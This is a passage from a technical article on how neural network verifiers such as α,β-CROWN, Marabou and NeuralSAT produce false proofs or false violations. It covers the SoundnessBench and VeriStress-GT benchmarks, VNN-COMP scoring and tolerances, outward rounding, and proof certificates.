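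(The last column is calculated from percentages that the paper averages over networks, which leaves a range for Marabou. PyRAT and the newer Marabou do not support the vision transformers.)

The false proofs were concentrated on a few kinds of network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed only on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across the image and outputs the average at each position. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. It calculated them as if the window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by any other distance. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two tools shared the faulty code, their agreement on a proof was weak evidence that the proof was correct.

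The 2023 version of Marabou gave wrong answers on a tanh network and on both vision transformers. It also reported proofs for every transformer instance that had no planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of these instances. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it used Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause is unknown.

SoundnessBench can miss substantial errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, such as shrinking the input region and the bounds on hidden neurons. A reduction of more than 2% excludes the planted counterexamples, but the first false proof appeared only at 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. In another test, false proofs appeared only when the tools discarded 38% to 45% of new subproblems. The original bounds were apparently so loose that moderate errors did not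 make them positive. The benchmark is therefore unlikely to reveal rounding errors, which are far smaller.

Whether a counterexample stays hidden also depends on the search method. VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance has a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, resolved every instance correctly, so it found a counterexample for each.

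### VeriStress-GT: true properties with adjustable difficulty

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach in VeriStress-GT, published in May 2026. Their main test set has 225 instances built to be robust, so every reported violation should be false. Nine construction methods make it possible to increase the difficulty without changing the answer. They include:

- **Paired ReLUs.** One ReLU receives 1 + t and the other 1 − t, where t might range from −5 to 5. Both are unstable, but their inputs add up to 2, so the larger output is always at least 1. Interval arithmetic allows both outputs to be 0. Adding more pairs makes the proof harder.
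- **Contracting layers.** Each layer shrinks the difference between any two inputs by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.9, at most 35% of a perturbation remains after ten layers, which is too little to overcome the correct label's lead.
- **Exact radius.** A MILP solver finds the smallest ε at which a counterexample appears. The instance then uses between 50% and 99.99% of that value.
- **Polynomial networks.** The region stops just short of a known point on the boundary between two labels. A numerical search then checks that no other part of the boundary enters the region.

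Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on CPUs with a limit of 600 seconds.

| Verifier | Proved | False violation | Timed out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Many of the eight false violations have been attributed to numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers reported violations when ε was set to 99.9% of the exact radius. Mathematical proofs establish robustness for 172 of the instances, but the intended answers for the other 53 are less certain. Of these, the 31 exact-radius instances rely on a MILP solver, which has its own tolerances, and the 22 polynomial instances rely on a search that could miss part of the boundary.

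A test set of true properties cannot expose false proofs, so Troxell and colleagues also generated instances with ε larger than the exact radius, where the property is false. These instances revealed a serious bug in a popular verifier that the paper does not name. A robustness property fails if any wrong label can win. A routine in the verifier checked the wrong labels one after another but returned only the result for the last one. If an earlier label could win but the last could not, the verifier reported the network as robust. The bug occurred only when a mixed-integer preprocessing step was switched on, and the developers have fixed it.

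Adjusting the difficulty also shows where each tool reaches its limits. PyRAT proved all 14 paired-ReLU instances and NeuralSAT proved 6. On the exact-radius instances, however, NeuralSAT proved 27 of 31 and PyRAT proved 19. In a separate test on polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances when the region stopped 0.005 short of the known boundary point, four when the gap was 0.001, and one when it was 0.0001.

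To explain such timeouts, Troxell and colleagues measured five features of each instance, including the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds and the share of unstable units. The features interact; for example, the share of unstable units had little effect on timeouts when the margin depended on only a few inputs.

### How the competition handles disagreement

VNN-COMP settles disagreements between tools by running the network on the reported counterexample. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses gains points only if it gets more than 15 answers right for every wrong one.

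A false proof comes to light this way only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant could refute any of them. The organisers later found the results unsound. The current transformer benchmark has the same weakness, because its designers removed nearly all the images for which attacks could find counterexamples. For CIFAR-100, they kept some such images, about 18% of the instances, to help catch unsound tools.

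The organisers first noticed in 2025 that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, first accepting only inputs that violated the property on their own machine, then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table covers the regular track.

| Tool | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
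| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

(The counts include reported violations without a counterexample.)

Each tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained wrong answers. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of proving anything, lost 382 of its 1,122 accepted "proofs". For the real verifiers, some of the additional wrong answers may not be errors. If the true margin is positive but below 10⁻⁶, the property holds and the proof is correct, but the tolerant check still accepts a counterexample.

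### The costs of checking and outward rounding

Running the network on a counterexample again is quick and catches most false violations, whatever caused them, but it cannot detect a false proof. When the output is near the threshold, the result can depend on the machine, so Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that work on all hardware.

Outward rounding prevents false proofs due to rounding but makes the bounds looser. In the three-digit example, the property "y never exceeds 101" is true, but rounding up gives a bound of 102, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Computing with intervals instead of single numbers also takes longer. Outward rounding does not protect against bugs, such as the mistaken assumption about pooling windows in auto_LiRPA.

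### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's proof that a separate program can check. The checker does not have to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier and can use exact fractions without taking too long.

The earlier network with p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − 1) and output y = p − q illustrates this. A certificate for the claim that y is always greater than −0.25 shows that the opposite, y ≤ −0.25, leads to a contradiction for every combination of phases.

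| p | q | Conditions | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | y = 1 and y ≤ −0.25 | 1 ≤ −0.25 |
| active | inactive | y = x, x ≥ 0 and y ≤ −0.25 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 | 1 ≤ 0 |
| inactive | inactive | y = 0 and y ≤ −0.25 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |

The checker confirms that the four cases cover every possibility and that each contradiction follows from the conditions of its case. For larger networks, the certificate lists the multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. If the proof uses a triangle relaxation, the certificate must also include a justification for the bounds l and u that define the triangle.

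The main drawback is size, because every final subproblem needs its own contradiction. In a search that splits each problem in two, about half of the subproblems are final, so β-CROWN's roughly 208,000 subproblems per instance on the CIFAR-10 Base network would require about 100,000 contradictions. The verifier has to store them all, and the checker has to check each one.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers are each tied to one base verifier, so they cannot check the answers of most other tools. Work on certificates is growing, however. Kaulen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer on generating and checking proofs and one by Elboher and colleagues on using abstraction to produce proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also name mandatory certificates for "proved" answers as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

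If the checker is correct, a certificate checked with exact fractions rules out wrong results caused by rounding errors or search bugs in the verifier. But it proves the property for the network's mathematical formula, so it does not cover rounding when the network itself runs. It also does not show that the property was written down correctly.
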